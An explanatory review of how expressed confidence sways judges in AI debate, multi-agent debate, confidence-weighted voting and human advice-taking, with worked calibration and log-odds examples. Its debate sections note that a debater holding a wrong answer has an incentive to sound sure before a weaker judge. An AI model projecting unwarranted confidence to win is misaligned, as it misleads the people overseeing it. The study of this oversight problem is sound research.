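# Confidence as a persuasion cue in AI debate and multi-agent answer aggregation

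## What is expressed confidence, and where do judges meet it?

Expressed confidence is how sure a speaker claims to be or sounds, whether through a number, a phrase or a tone. It matters most when the judge, whoever settles the final answer after hearing others, cannot check that answer. Suppose a person who is not a pharmacist, and cannot reach one, asks three language models whether two medicines are safe to take together. One model answers yes with 95% certainty, while the other two lean towards no at 60% each.

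The outcome depends on how the person uses those numbers. A majority vote gives "no", two to one. Following the most confident model gives "yes". Adding the percentages gives "no", 120 to 95, while adding the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1−p), the scale on which independent evidence adds up) gives "yes", 2.9 to 0.8. None of these methods uses any pharmacology, and the results would be the same if the most confident model reported 95% for every answer it gave.

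### Four settings

Psychologists have long studied the problem in people who take advice, with a procedure they call the judge-advisor system. A participant estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that the participant closes:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

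Someone who first guesses 400 km, hears 500 km and settles on 430 km has given the advice a weight of 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Weighting both estimates equally is usually better when the advice is independent and well meant, so most people give advice too little weight. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes more recent experiments in which AI systems give the advice.

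In AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a zero-sum game in which each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. They debated little-known scientific and technical developments, and the judges were members of the public or weaker models. Such experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed.

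How much a debater's manner influences a judge depends on what the judge does with the arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes judges who treat a critic's speech as claims to verify from judges who treat it as testimony to summarise. A judge who only summarises the speech has little to judge it by except how it sounds.

In the basic form of multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually before a final vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early example, mostly used three copies of a ChatGPT model and two rounds. Each copy received the others' solutions and was asked to update its own. With no outside judge, every agent judges its peers, and a confident answer can lead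 other agents to change theirs before the vote. Some designs add a central agent. The prompt in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives this agent a list of its peers' verdicts on a claim, each with a stated probability and a short justification, and asks it to reach its own verdict on the merits rather than follow the majority.

The word "debate" regularly causes confusion because it refers to two different setups. AI debate is adversarial. Each side tries to win, so a debater with the wrong answer has an incentive to sound sure of it. Multi-agent debate is cooperative. The agents look for a common answer and none gains by winning, so misplaced confidence is more likely to be a mistake than a tactic. It is also less likely to be challenged, because no agent is assigned to attack it. Du and colleagues found their agents "relatively agreeable" and suspected that training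 on human feedback had made them so.

Some protocols mix adversarial debate with cooperative deliberation. In the protocol that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic may agree with the model whose answer it examines, and both can win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the weaker judge but has the stronger models work together to narrow their disagreement to a point that the judge can check. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, some judges read an adversarial debate and then deliberated with one another before giving a final answer.

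A formula can also replace the judge. A plain vote counts each answer once, while a confidence-weighted vote weights each answer by some function of its stated confidence. The weighted vote uses only the answers and their stated confidence, not the arguments behind them. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that, for independent voters, the weights that minimise error are the log-odds of each voter's accuracy. A confidence-weighted vote uses each voter's stated confidence in place of that accuracy.

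### What a judge can see

A speaker who expresses confidence also has some internal level of certainty, which listeners cannot observe directly. Researchers estimate a language model's internal certainty from token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, or from how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call confidence inferred from token probabilities "implicit" and confidence that the model puts into words "explicit".

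A judge sees only the outward signs of confidence. The plainest is a number, such as a probability of 95% or a rating of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Verbal signs include hedges such as "I am not very sure" and expressions of certainty such as "without a doubt". Tone is harder to define. It includes flat assertions with no marker of certainty, which many listeners take as a sign of knowledge.

A model's stated confidence can be only weakly related to its internal certainty. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 openly available models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10, and compared the ratings with the probabilities the models had assigned to the chosen options. Across questions, the average correlation was 0.135. Whoever runs a model can sometimes read those probabilities and use them to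 weight votes. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) tested weights based on such probabilities and weights based on self-reported confidence. A vote weighted by token probabilities does not use expressed confidence, so its success is no evidence that the models' own statements deserve weight.

People have a related difficulty, which *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) calls the mapping problem. Participants worked in pairs to judge which of two brief displays contained a slightly brighter pattern, and each moved a marker up to five steps to show how sure they were. Two people with the same inner evidence may move the marker by different amounts. A partner who relies on the marker, using what psychologists call the confidence heuristic, then compares the two ratings as if both people used the scale in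 the same way.

The same problem is worse with words, because "fairly sure" and "I believe" have no common unit. Bang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which pairs gained more from working together when they shared a vocabulary, such as degrees of "sure", than when they mixed "sure" with "know". For language models, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways of turning hedges into numbers, including scores from human annotators and interpretation in context by a second model. It also warns that a hedge may reflect a style learned in training instead of what the model knows. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) turns hedges into numbers by having three small models score sentences from 0 to 100 for how confident they sound, ignoring whether the content is true, which puts them in much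 the same position as a judge who cannot check the content.

Listeners have the least protection against tone. Steyvers and Peters write that language models seem reluctant to express doubt, possibly because the human preferences used in training favour answers without it. People rely heavily on hedges when they are present, so their absence can raise trust further. Non-experts may also respond to superficial features such as an answer's length. However, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which matching the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence brought readers' trust closer to the model's actual accuracy.

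### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between a speaker's stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. If a speaker is well calibrated, claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. An overconfident speaker is right less often than its stated confidence implies. Discrimination is how well confidence separates a speaker's right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

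A speaker can have either property without the other. In the table below, two invented speakers give the same ten answers, six of them right, and differ only in the confidence they express.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Speaker A | 95% | 95% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 95% | 95% | 85% | 85% | 95% |
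| Speaker B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Speaker A gives every right answer a higher number than every wrong one, so its discrimination is perfect, with an AUROC of 1. But its numbers are far too high, averaging 91% when the speaker is right 60% of the time. Speaker B is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint about which answers to doubt. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general terms, noting that a constant forecast equal to the base rate is always calibrated but uninformative.

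Expected calibration error measures miscalibration. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. With separate bins for 95% and 85%, Speaker A's error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37, and Speaker B's is zero. The result depends on the choice of bins. A single bin for everything above 80% would lower Speaker A's error to 0.31. Lin and colleagues note that such choices can change which method looks best.

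The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a speaker minimises the expected penalty by stating the true probability. If the chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest at c = p. For example, a speaker with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.24 if they say 60%, but about 0.36 if they say 95%.

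Speaker B gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.24 against Speaker A's 0.29, even though Speaker B offers no help in picking out errors. In a standard decomposition, the score equals a miscalibration term, minus a term for how far accuracy varies between confidence levels, plus a term that depends only on the overall share of right answers. Speaker A's figures are 0.29 − 0.24 + 0.24 and Speaker B's are 0 − 0 + 0.24. Separating right answers from wrong ones lowers Speaker A's score by 0.24, the most possible, but overconfidence raises it by 0.29.

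Whether Speaker A or Speaker B is more useful depends on whether the judge has a record of Speaker A's past answers. With that record, a judge could learn to read 85% as "wrong" and would then make no errors on this table, whereas reinterpreting Speaker B's numbers would give the judge no more information. Without it, Speaker A can mislead the judge. For example, if another adviser with Speaker B's habits had answered question 3 correctly at 60%, a judge who backed the higher number would choose Speaker A's wrong answer. Discrimination is enough to rank one speaker's claims, but comparing claims from different speakers also requires their numbers to mean the same thing.

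Real models fall between the two extremes. GPT-3.5, now an old model, was overconfident on a set of multiple-choice questions and had an AUROC of 0.778, in results that Steyvers and Peters reproduce. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) works through a case in which a model's confidence is well calibrated but only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Cutting the model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means also withholding more than half of its correct answers.

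### The question for all four settings

Weighting by expressed confidence helps if it makes the final answer more likely to be true than equal weighting does, and hurts if it makes it less likely. In a vote, equal weighting is a plain count. For a person with one adviser, it means settling on the midpoint between their own estimate and the adviser's. In AI debate, equal weights on two opposing speakers cancel out, so the natural baseline is a judge who decides on the arguments and ignores how sure each side sounds. In multi-agent debate, confidence can affect the result when agents revise their answers, and again if the closing vote uses it.

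Weighting votes by confidence leaves most verdicts unchanged. On a yes-or-no question, ties aside, it changes the verdict only when the minority is confident enough to outweigh the majority. Weighting therefore makes verdicts more accurate overall if these confident minorities are right more than half the time, and less accurate if they are right less than half the time. Speakers' accuracy on other questions doesn't affect whether weighting helps.

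Carro and colleagues made the comparison with panels of human judges. Before reading a debate, the panels chose the true statement in 43.1% of cases by plain vote and in 45.8% when each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence. After the debate, the figures were 62.5% and 65.3%. Weighting added less than three percentage points both times, compared with a gain of nearly twenty points after the debate.

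## When does backing the more confident answer raise accuracy?

A confident minority should win a vote when its evidence outweighs the majority's. Probability theory gives an exact way to compare the two sides if the question has two possible answers that are equally likely at the outset, and the speakers are calibrated and make errors independently. Experiments with pairs of people show what happens when some of these conditions fail.

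### The log-odds vote

Suppose a speaker is right with probability p, whichever answer is true. A "yes" from that speaker is then p/(1 − p) times as likely if the true answer is yes as if it is no, so it multiplies the odds of "yes" by that ratio. A "no" divides the odds by the same ratio. If the speakers err independently, a judge who starts from even odds can combine all the votes:

odds of "yes" = (product of p/(1 − p) for everyone who says yes) / (product of p/(1 − p) for everyone who says no)

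Logarithms turn the products into sums. Each vote adds its speaker's log-odds to the total for the answer it supports, and the answer with the larger total is more likely to be true. No other way of counting the votes is right more often, because this one picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes.

Nitzan and Paroush published the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, also credit an unpublished 1979 proof by Shapley. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, describe the rule as, in effect, a restatement of Bayes' theorem. A speaker's weight depends only on their own accuracy, so it stays the same in every group.

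The original theorem gives each voter a fixed weight based on their accuracy on that kind of question, whereas stated confidence changes from question to question. Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, extends the theorem to other inputs, including degrees of belief. A statement's weight is the logarithm of how many times more likely the speaker is to make it if one answer is true than if the other is. A claim of 0.9 gets a weight equal to the log-odds of 0.9 if the speaker is calibrated, but only the log-odds of 0.6 if the speaker's 0.9 claims are right 60% of the time.

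If speaker A states 0.9 confidence in one answer and speakers B and C each state 0.6 confidence in the other, the weighted vote goes to A, because A's log-odds of 2.20 exceed B and C's combined 0.81. The odds in A's favour are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so A's answer is right in 80% of such disagreements. A plain vote would choose B and C's answer, which is right in 20% of them.

Now suppose that A is overconfident and its "0.9" claims are right only 60% of the time. The weighted vote still goes to A, because the stated numbers are the same. But the true odds are now 1.5 to 2.25, so in this disagreement A's answer is right 40% of the time and B and C's answer is right 60% of the time.

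Some overconfidence does no harm in this example, because backing A is the better choice as long as its "0.9" claims are right more than 69% of the time. Underconfidence can also lower accuracy. If A's "0.6" claims are right 90% of the time, the weighted vote still goes to B and C when they both disagree with A, although they are right in only 20% of those cases.

### What shared errors do to the sum

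Adding log-odds treats every vote as new evidence. Suppose B and C took their answer from the same article, so that they are always right or wrong together. Their two votes then carry no more information than one, and their combined log-odds are 0.41 instead of 0.81. If A is calibrated, A's answer is right 86% of the time, up from 80%. If A's "0.9" claims are right only 60% of the time, the two answers are equally likely to be right.

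The damage is greater when the confident speakers are the ones who share an error. Suppose two speakers put 0.9 confidence in one answer, five put 0.7 in the other, and all seven are calibrated. The rule gives the pair a total weight of 4.39 and the five 4.24, so the pair wins. If the pair relied on a single source, though, their evidence is worth only 2.20. The five are then right 88% of the time, and a plain vote would choose their answer, but the weighted vote still chooses the pair's.

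Grofman and colleagues report a model by Owen in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability α and otherwise votes independently. All voters, including the leader, have the same accuracy p when deciding independently. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.2, 68% of a large group votes correctly when the leader is right, but only 48% when the leader is wrong. The majority therefore always sides with the leader and is right 60% of the time, and adding more voters does not raise this. If everyone had voted independently, the majority's accuracy would have approached 100% as the group grew.

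The same model shows how far to reduce the weight of a bloc of n people who all vote the same way. Instead of n times the log-odds of p, the bloc should get approximately

log[p/(1 − p)] + (n − 1) × log[(α + (1 − α)p) / (α + (1 − α)(1 − p))]

The first term is the leader's vote at full weight, and the second is everyone else's votes at reduced weight. For twenty people with p = 0.6, independent votes would give odds of about 3,300 to 1. If each follower copies the leader half the time (α = 0.5), the odds fall to about 19 to 1. As α approaches 1, the combined weight approaches that of a single vote.

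Dependence can also help when one speaker tends to err on questions the others get right. Shapley and Grofman consider three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right with probability r. If r = 0.9, a voter picked at random is right 60% of the time and the majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 65% for the majority of three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. A unanimous vote in this group is always wrong, so the best rule is to reject it and otherwise follow the majority.

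For more ordinary cases, Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting voters into blocs that err independently. The judge finds the best rule within each bloc, then weights the bloc's verdict by the log-odds that it is correct. To do this, the judge must know which voters tend to make the same errors. Researchers who combine language models have to estimate this from past answers.

### Pairs who share their confidence

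Pairs are convenient for studying the effect of confidence because two people who disagree can't use a majority vote. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) gave pairs the faint-pattern task that Bang and colleagues later adopted. Participants saw two brief displays of patterns and had to pick the display containing one pattern with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each participant first chose alone. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision, and then learned the correct answer.

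The researchers measured sensitivity, which is how steeply a person's choices shift from one display to the other as the contrast difference grows. They compared each pair's joint sensitivity with the predictions of four models. In the table below, s₁ and s₂ are the two members' sensitivities, and the last two columns give the pair's predicted sensitivity when the better member's sensitivity is 1.

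| What the pair uses when members disagree | Predicted sensitivity | Equal partners | Partner one-fifth as sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin flip | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| The more accurate member's answer | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each member's confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| Each member's signal and its reliability | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.02 |

In the confidence-sharing model, each member reports the contrast difference they perceived, divided by the noise in their perception. The pair adds the two reports, which have opposite signs if the members disagree, so it chooses the more confident member's answer. If the noise levels are σ₁ and σ₂, the sum grows with the true difference at a rate of 1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂, and its standard deviation is √2. Sensitivity is proportional to 1/σ, which gives the formula in the table. The pair beats its better member only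 if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger member's.

Honest confidence can make a pair worse than its better member, because a confidence report reflects both the size of the signal and the observer's ability. When a poor observer feels sure, the contrast difference must be large if it is real, so a better partner would probably have seen it too. If the partner saw the opposite, the poor observer is probably wrong. A pair that only compares confidence can't draw this inference. The log-odds rule has the same limitation here, because the two reports both depend on the size of the contrast difference on that trial and so are not independent.

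The first experiment, with 15 pairs of similar ability, ruled out the first two models because the pairs were more sensitive than their better members. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one or both members' displays. The 11 pairs still outperformed their better members when both displays were equally clear or equally noisy. When only one display was noisy, the pairs did no better than their better members, and most pairs with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4 did worse. These results matched the confidence-sharing model and contradicted the model in which pairs share the full signal.

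Two further experiments separated the exchange of confidence from feedback. Pairs who saw each other's choices and learned the correct answers, but could not otherwise communicate, did no better than their better member, while pairs who could talk did better even without learning the answers. The support for confidence sharing is indirect, because the participants talked freely and the researchers inferred what they had exchanged from how well each formula fitted the results.

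### When most people are wrong

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) found that the gain doesn't require communication. Thirty-eight people did the same kind of visual task alone and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat then grouped them by accuracy into 19 "virtual pairs", rescaled the ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread, and took the more confident member's answer on each trial.

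The more confident answer was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair, and it was more accurate in 18 of the 19 pairs. Adding a third person raised accuracy to 71.9%. The pattern was the same without rescaling. Choosing the more confident answer also helped in a second study, which asked which of two European countries had the larger area or population. When two people disagreed on these tasks, the more confident one was more often right.

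Koriat then used a set of questions, many of which most people get wrong. Participants judged which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes had the larger area. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Majority view | Better member | Weaker member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | Right | 81.6 | 80.6 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
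| Lines | Wrong | 25.0 | 26.3 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| Shapes | Right | 83.3 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| Shapes | Wrong | 28.1 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 |

Following the more confident member was the best of the four options when most people were right, but the worst when most people were wrong. In that case, following the less confident member would have been best. "Better" and "weaker" refer to a member's accuracy over the whole task, so the weaker member sometimes scores higher in a single row.

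Koriat's explanation is that people are more confident in answers that most others would also choose, even when they don't know what others have answered. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) had already found that accuracy rose with confidence on general-knowledge questions that most people answered correctly, but fell as confidence rose on questions that most people answered wrongly. For example, when two people disagree, the more confident one is usually right about whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, but is more likely to be wrong about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia.

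In Koriat's model, people consider a sample of clues, choose the answer that most of them support, and feel more confident the more the clues agree. People with similar experience draw on much the same pool of clues. Suppose that 70% of the clues about Australia's capital point to Sydney, which is the wrong answer, and that each person draws three at random. About 78% of people will choose Sydney, and for 44% of them all three clues will agree. All three will agree for only 12.5% of the people who choose Canberra. If one person from each group is paired at random and their confidence differs, the more confident one will favour Sydney 84% of the time.

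This can happen even when errors are independent. In the example, everyone draws clues separately and nobody copies anyone else. The log-odds rule fails because the speakers aren't calibrated on this question, even if they are well calibrated across general knowledge.

A judge who can't tell which questions are misleading has to consider how common they are. Over both tasks, choosing the more confident answer beat the better member by 3.4 percentage points on questions the majority got right, but did worse by 6.7 points on the misleading ones, which the majority got wrong. On those figures, the rule beats the better member overall if fewer than about a third of the questions are misleading. Commenting on the study in The Psychologist, Ralph Hertwig asked whether any cues could identify misleading questions in advance, so that people would know when to follow the less confident member.

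Koriat also repeated the line and shape tasks with the same people a week later and chose each person's more confident answer from the two sessions. On questions that most people got right, the more confident answers were 2.7 points more accurate than the less confident ones, compared with 6.6 points when the answers came from two different people. Koriat attributes the smaller benefit to dependence between one person's answers, which had a correlation of 0.63 across the two sessions, compared with 0.02 for answers from two different people.

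### Can the rule replace discussion?

Bang and colleagues applied Koriat's rule to 29 pairs who had also made joint decisions. The members differed in ability, unlike those of Koriat's virtual pairs. Each pair completed 256 trials of the faint-pattern task. When members disagreed, a randomly chosen member saw both confidence markers and decided for the pair. In 15 of the pairs, the members could also talk before that decision.

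Backing the more confident answer was more accurate than relying on the better member alone only when the weaker member's sensitivity was more than about 60% of the stronger member's. The threshold is lower, at 41%, in the confidence-sharing model, which assumes that people know exactly how noisy their own perception is. Decisions made through discussion were about as accurate as backing the more confident answer when the weaker member's sensitivity was above 80% of the stronger member's, and more accurate when it was lower.

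The pairs apparently learned whose confidence to trust. They more often followed the member whose confidence showed better discrimination, and differences in discrimination explained about 30% of the variation in whose answer prevailed. The results were similar whether or not the members could talk, which suggests that seeing the markers and learning the correct answers were enough for this task. Choosing the faster answer instead of the more confident one worked much worse, improving on the better member in only five pairs.

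Rescaling the ratings helped pairs of similar ability, because it removed differences in how the two people used the scale. But in pairs of unequal ability, it removed some of the evidence about which member was better and slightly reduced accuracy.

The same trade-off appears in confidence matching, in which partners' confidence ratings become more alike as they work together. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment by Bang and others in which the more confident answer automatically became the joint decision. Participants' ratings were closer together than when they worked alone, and this matching produced the largest gains when partners were equally able. Matching prevents the person who habitually gives higher ratings from winning every disagreement, but it also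 gives the weaker member of an unequal pair more influence than their accuracy justifies.

*When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse* (Koriat, 2015) reports that discussion improved accuracy where individuals tended to be right and reduced it where they tended to be wrong. In one experiment, 40 real pairs judged lines, with half the items chosen because most people had got them wrong. A second experiment used true-or-false geography questions. Both effects were larger than those of simply choosing the more confident answer. Where individuals tended to be wrong, discussion also made people more confident in their errors.

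These tasks gave participants little chance to prove that an answer was right. Koriat contrasts them with reasoning problems studied by Trouche and others, where groups usually adopted the correct answer if any member had it, even when the member with the wrong answer was more confident. A sound argument can overcome confidence when the person who found the answer is willing and able to explain it, and listeners can follow the argument and know enough to recognise that it is sound.

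Blanchard and colleagues studied trait confidence, a person's stable tendency to feel sure across tasks. They screened 1,189 people and formed 105 pairs, each with two less confident members, two more confident members, or one of each. All pairs answered general-knowledge questions with two options. In one condition, partners saw each other's answer and numerical confidence before answering again separately. In another, they talked and agreed on a joint answer.

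Pairs with two less confident members improved by 8.7 percentage points after seeing each other's ratings and by 6.6 points after talking, a difference that could be due to chance. Mixed pairs improved by 4.6 points after seeing ratings and 10.3 after talking, and pairs with two more confident members improved by 5.9 and 10.4. Talking therefore mattered more when at least one member was habitually confident, perhaps because having to agree made that person reconsider. Partners' ratings converged in both conditions, but there was no good evidence that this convergence made them more accurate.

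Each of the study's tests had only ten usable questions and measured accuracy with low reliability. The talking condition always came after the one in which partners only saw ratings. No condition showed partners' answers without their confidence ratings, so the experiment can't separate the value of the ratings from that of a second opinion.

High trait confidence is also different from overconfidence. Even the habitually confident participants, when working alone, gave average confidence ratings between 68% and 72% and got about 75% of their answers right. Overconfidence seems more harmful. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding by the same researchers that decision errors increased more in overconfident pairs than in underconfident or well-calibrated ones. Two earlier studies of general knowledge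 found that working in pairs raised confidence without raising accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that confidence may not have been a reliable guide to accuracy on those questions.

### Weighting, averaging or choosing

A judge who hears two opinions can give them different weights, average them equally or choose one. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) compared these strategies mathematically for numerical estimates. They assumed that the judge's and the adviser's errors were independent, normally distributed and free of systematic bias.

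Let m be the variance of the adviser's errors divided by the variance of the judge's. If m is 1/3, the adviser is three times as accurate in this sense. The best final estimate gives the advice a weight of 1/(1 + m), which is 75% when m is 1/3. But the judge has to guess the ratio, so let k be the judge's guess. The error variance that remains, as a share of the judge's initial error variance, is then

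weighting: (k² + m)/(1 + k)²

averaging: (1 + m)/4

choosing: m if the judge takes the advice, and 1 if the judge ignores it

The table applies these formulas to six cases. Lower values are better.

| Adviser's accuracy relative to the judge's | Judge's belief | Weighting | Averaging | Choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Correct | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Equal | Judge is 3 times as accurate | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
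| 3 times | Correct | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 times | Judge is 3 times as accurate | 0.58 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 times | Correct | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 10 times | Adviser is 1.25 times as accurate | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

Weighting beats averaging whenever the chosen weight is closer to the ideal weight than 50% is. If the adviser is three times as accurate as the judge, any weight on the advice between 50% and 100% beats averaging. If they are equally accurate, averaging is ideal. A judge who infers accuracy from expressed confidence therefore does better than averaging if the adviser's confidence is roughly justified, but worse if the two are equally accurate and one merely sounds surer.

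Choosing one person's estimate discards the other person's independent information. Even when the judge always knows who is better, choosing beats averaging only if one person is more than three times as accurate as the other. Choosing beats weighting only when the difference in accuracy is large and the judge identifies the better person but greatly underestimates that difference, as in the last row. Weighting is also less risky, because a judge who misidentifies the better person still gives some weight to the more accurate estimate.

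In votes between two answers, the log-odds rule sometimes gives the same result as a plain vote or as following one expert. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three independent voters who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The third voter's log-odds are larger than those of the other two combined, so the group should always follow that voter. If the first voter's accuracy rises to 65%, any two voters outweigh the remaining one, and a plain majority is best. In a group of five with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%, the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the best member alone and 87.7% for a plain majority. Under the weighted vote, the two strongest members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

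The weights don't need to be exact, because an error matters only if it changes which combinations of voters can win. In the group of five, giving each strong member three times the weight of each weak one produces the same decisions as log-odds weights, even though the log-odds ratio is more than five to one.

There is less reason to weight answers by confidence in larger groups. With two people, the judge has to estimate only one ratio, but errors build up when there are many weights to estimate, and Bednarik and Schultze note that simple averaging then usually does better. Grofman and colleagues write that even the best weights seem to improve little on a plain majority in large groups. In *Harnessing the wisdom*, Litvinova, Herzog and Hertwig (2016) studied how people can combine their own repeated judgements. They concluded that someone who doesn't know what kind of questions they face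 is safer averaging every time than always choosing the more confident judgement.

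## Do people follow confident advisers, and what makes them stop?

Rules for weighting advice require knowing how accurate each adviser is, but people who ask for advice rarely know this. They see an answer and some sign of how confident the adviser is. They can discount that confidence only if they learn how often the adviser's confident answers are wrong.

### How far confidence moves people

In the judge-advisor system, the weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate towards the adviser's. In *Trust is a two-way street*, Haran and Weisel (2025) follow the usual practice of counting weights below 0 as 0 and weights above 1 as 1. They drop any case in which the advice matches the first estimate, because the formula would then divide by zero.

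*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) adapted the method so that participants could express doubt. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by spreading 100% over fourteen ranges between 90 and 230 pounds. A participant who puts 80% on 160–169 pounds and 20% on 170–179 has a best guess of 166.5 pounds, using the midpoint of each range. If the adviser says 190–199 pounds (midpoint 194.5) and the participant's best guess moves to 180.5, it has moved 14 of the 28 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5.

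People also give weight to cues unrelated to accuracy. In Haran and Weisel's experiments, the adviser first chose whether to entrust the participant with ten points, which were worth money, or only one. Participants then gave more weight to advice from advisers who had trusted them, whether the advice was good or poor. Confidence is a more sensible cue than being trusted, because a confident adviser may know more.

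People can prefer an overconfident adviser even when a better calibrated one is available. In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one in all three experiments.

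The students also thought the more confident adviser was more knowledgeable and, in the third experiment, believed that adviser had made more correct calls. A call is correct if the adviser gives a rising stock more than a 50% chance of rising, or a falling stock less than 50%, so raising a forecast from 70% to 95% doesn't change whether the call is correct. Students who enjoy effortful thinking seemed, if anything, to like the overconfident adviser more than other students did.

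The yes-or-no format may explain part of the preference. Sah and colleagues cite an argument by Keren and Teigen that people like extreme probabilities because they separate the options more clearly. A 95% forecast seems to settle whether to buy the stock, while a 60% forecast leaves the client almost as unsure as before.

### When confidence follows knowledge

The confidence heuristic, which means deferring to whoever sounds surer, works well if people sound sure only when they have good evidence. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested Thomas and McFadyen's game-theoretic version of it. This version assumes that speakers express confidence in proportion to what they know, that listeners find confident speakers more persuasive, and that both want the same outcome. Under those conditions, a pair can use the better evidence by deferring to the surer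 person, even when neither can put that evidence into words.

In the first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-generated likeness that their partner could not see. One closely resembled the suspect, and the other resembled nobody in particular. The partners talked for up to two minutes and then chose separately. Each earned 40p if both picked the suspect, 20p if both picked the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed.

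The partner with the good likeness prevailed in 60.9% of trials and the partner with the poor one in 31.9%. In a pilot study, people working alone had picked the suspect 73% of the time with a good likeness and 7% of the time with a poor one. After talking, partners with the good likeness were slightly less accurate than that, at 66%, and partners with the poor one were much more accurate, at 60%.

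A second experiment, with 41 pairs, used geometric shapes and only two options. The better-informed partner prevailed in 85.8% of trials and the other in 7.9%. These figures overstate how much persuasion occurred, because people with weak evidence would have picked the right shape about half the time anyway. A third experiment found similar effects whether partners talked face to face or typed messages, which suggests that the words mattered more than gestures or tone of voice. The better-informed partner also tended to suggest an answer first, which may itself have been persuasive.

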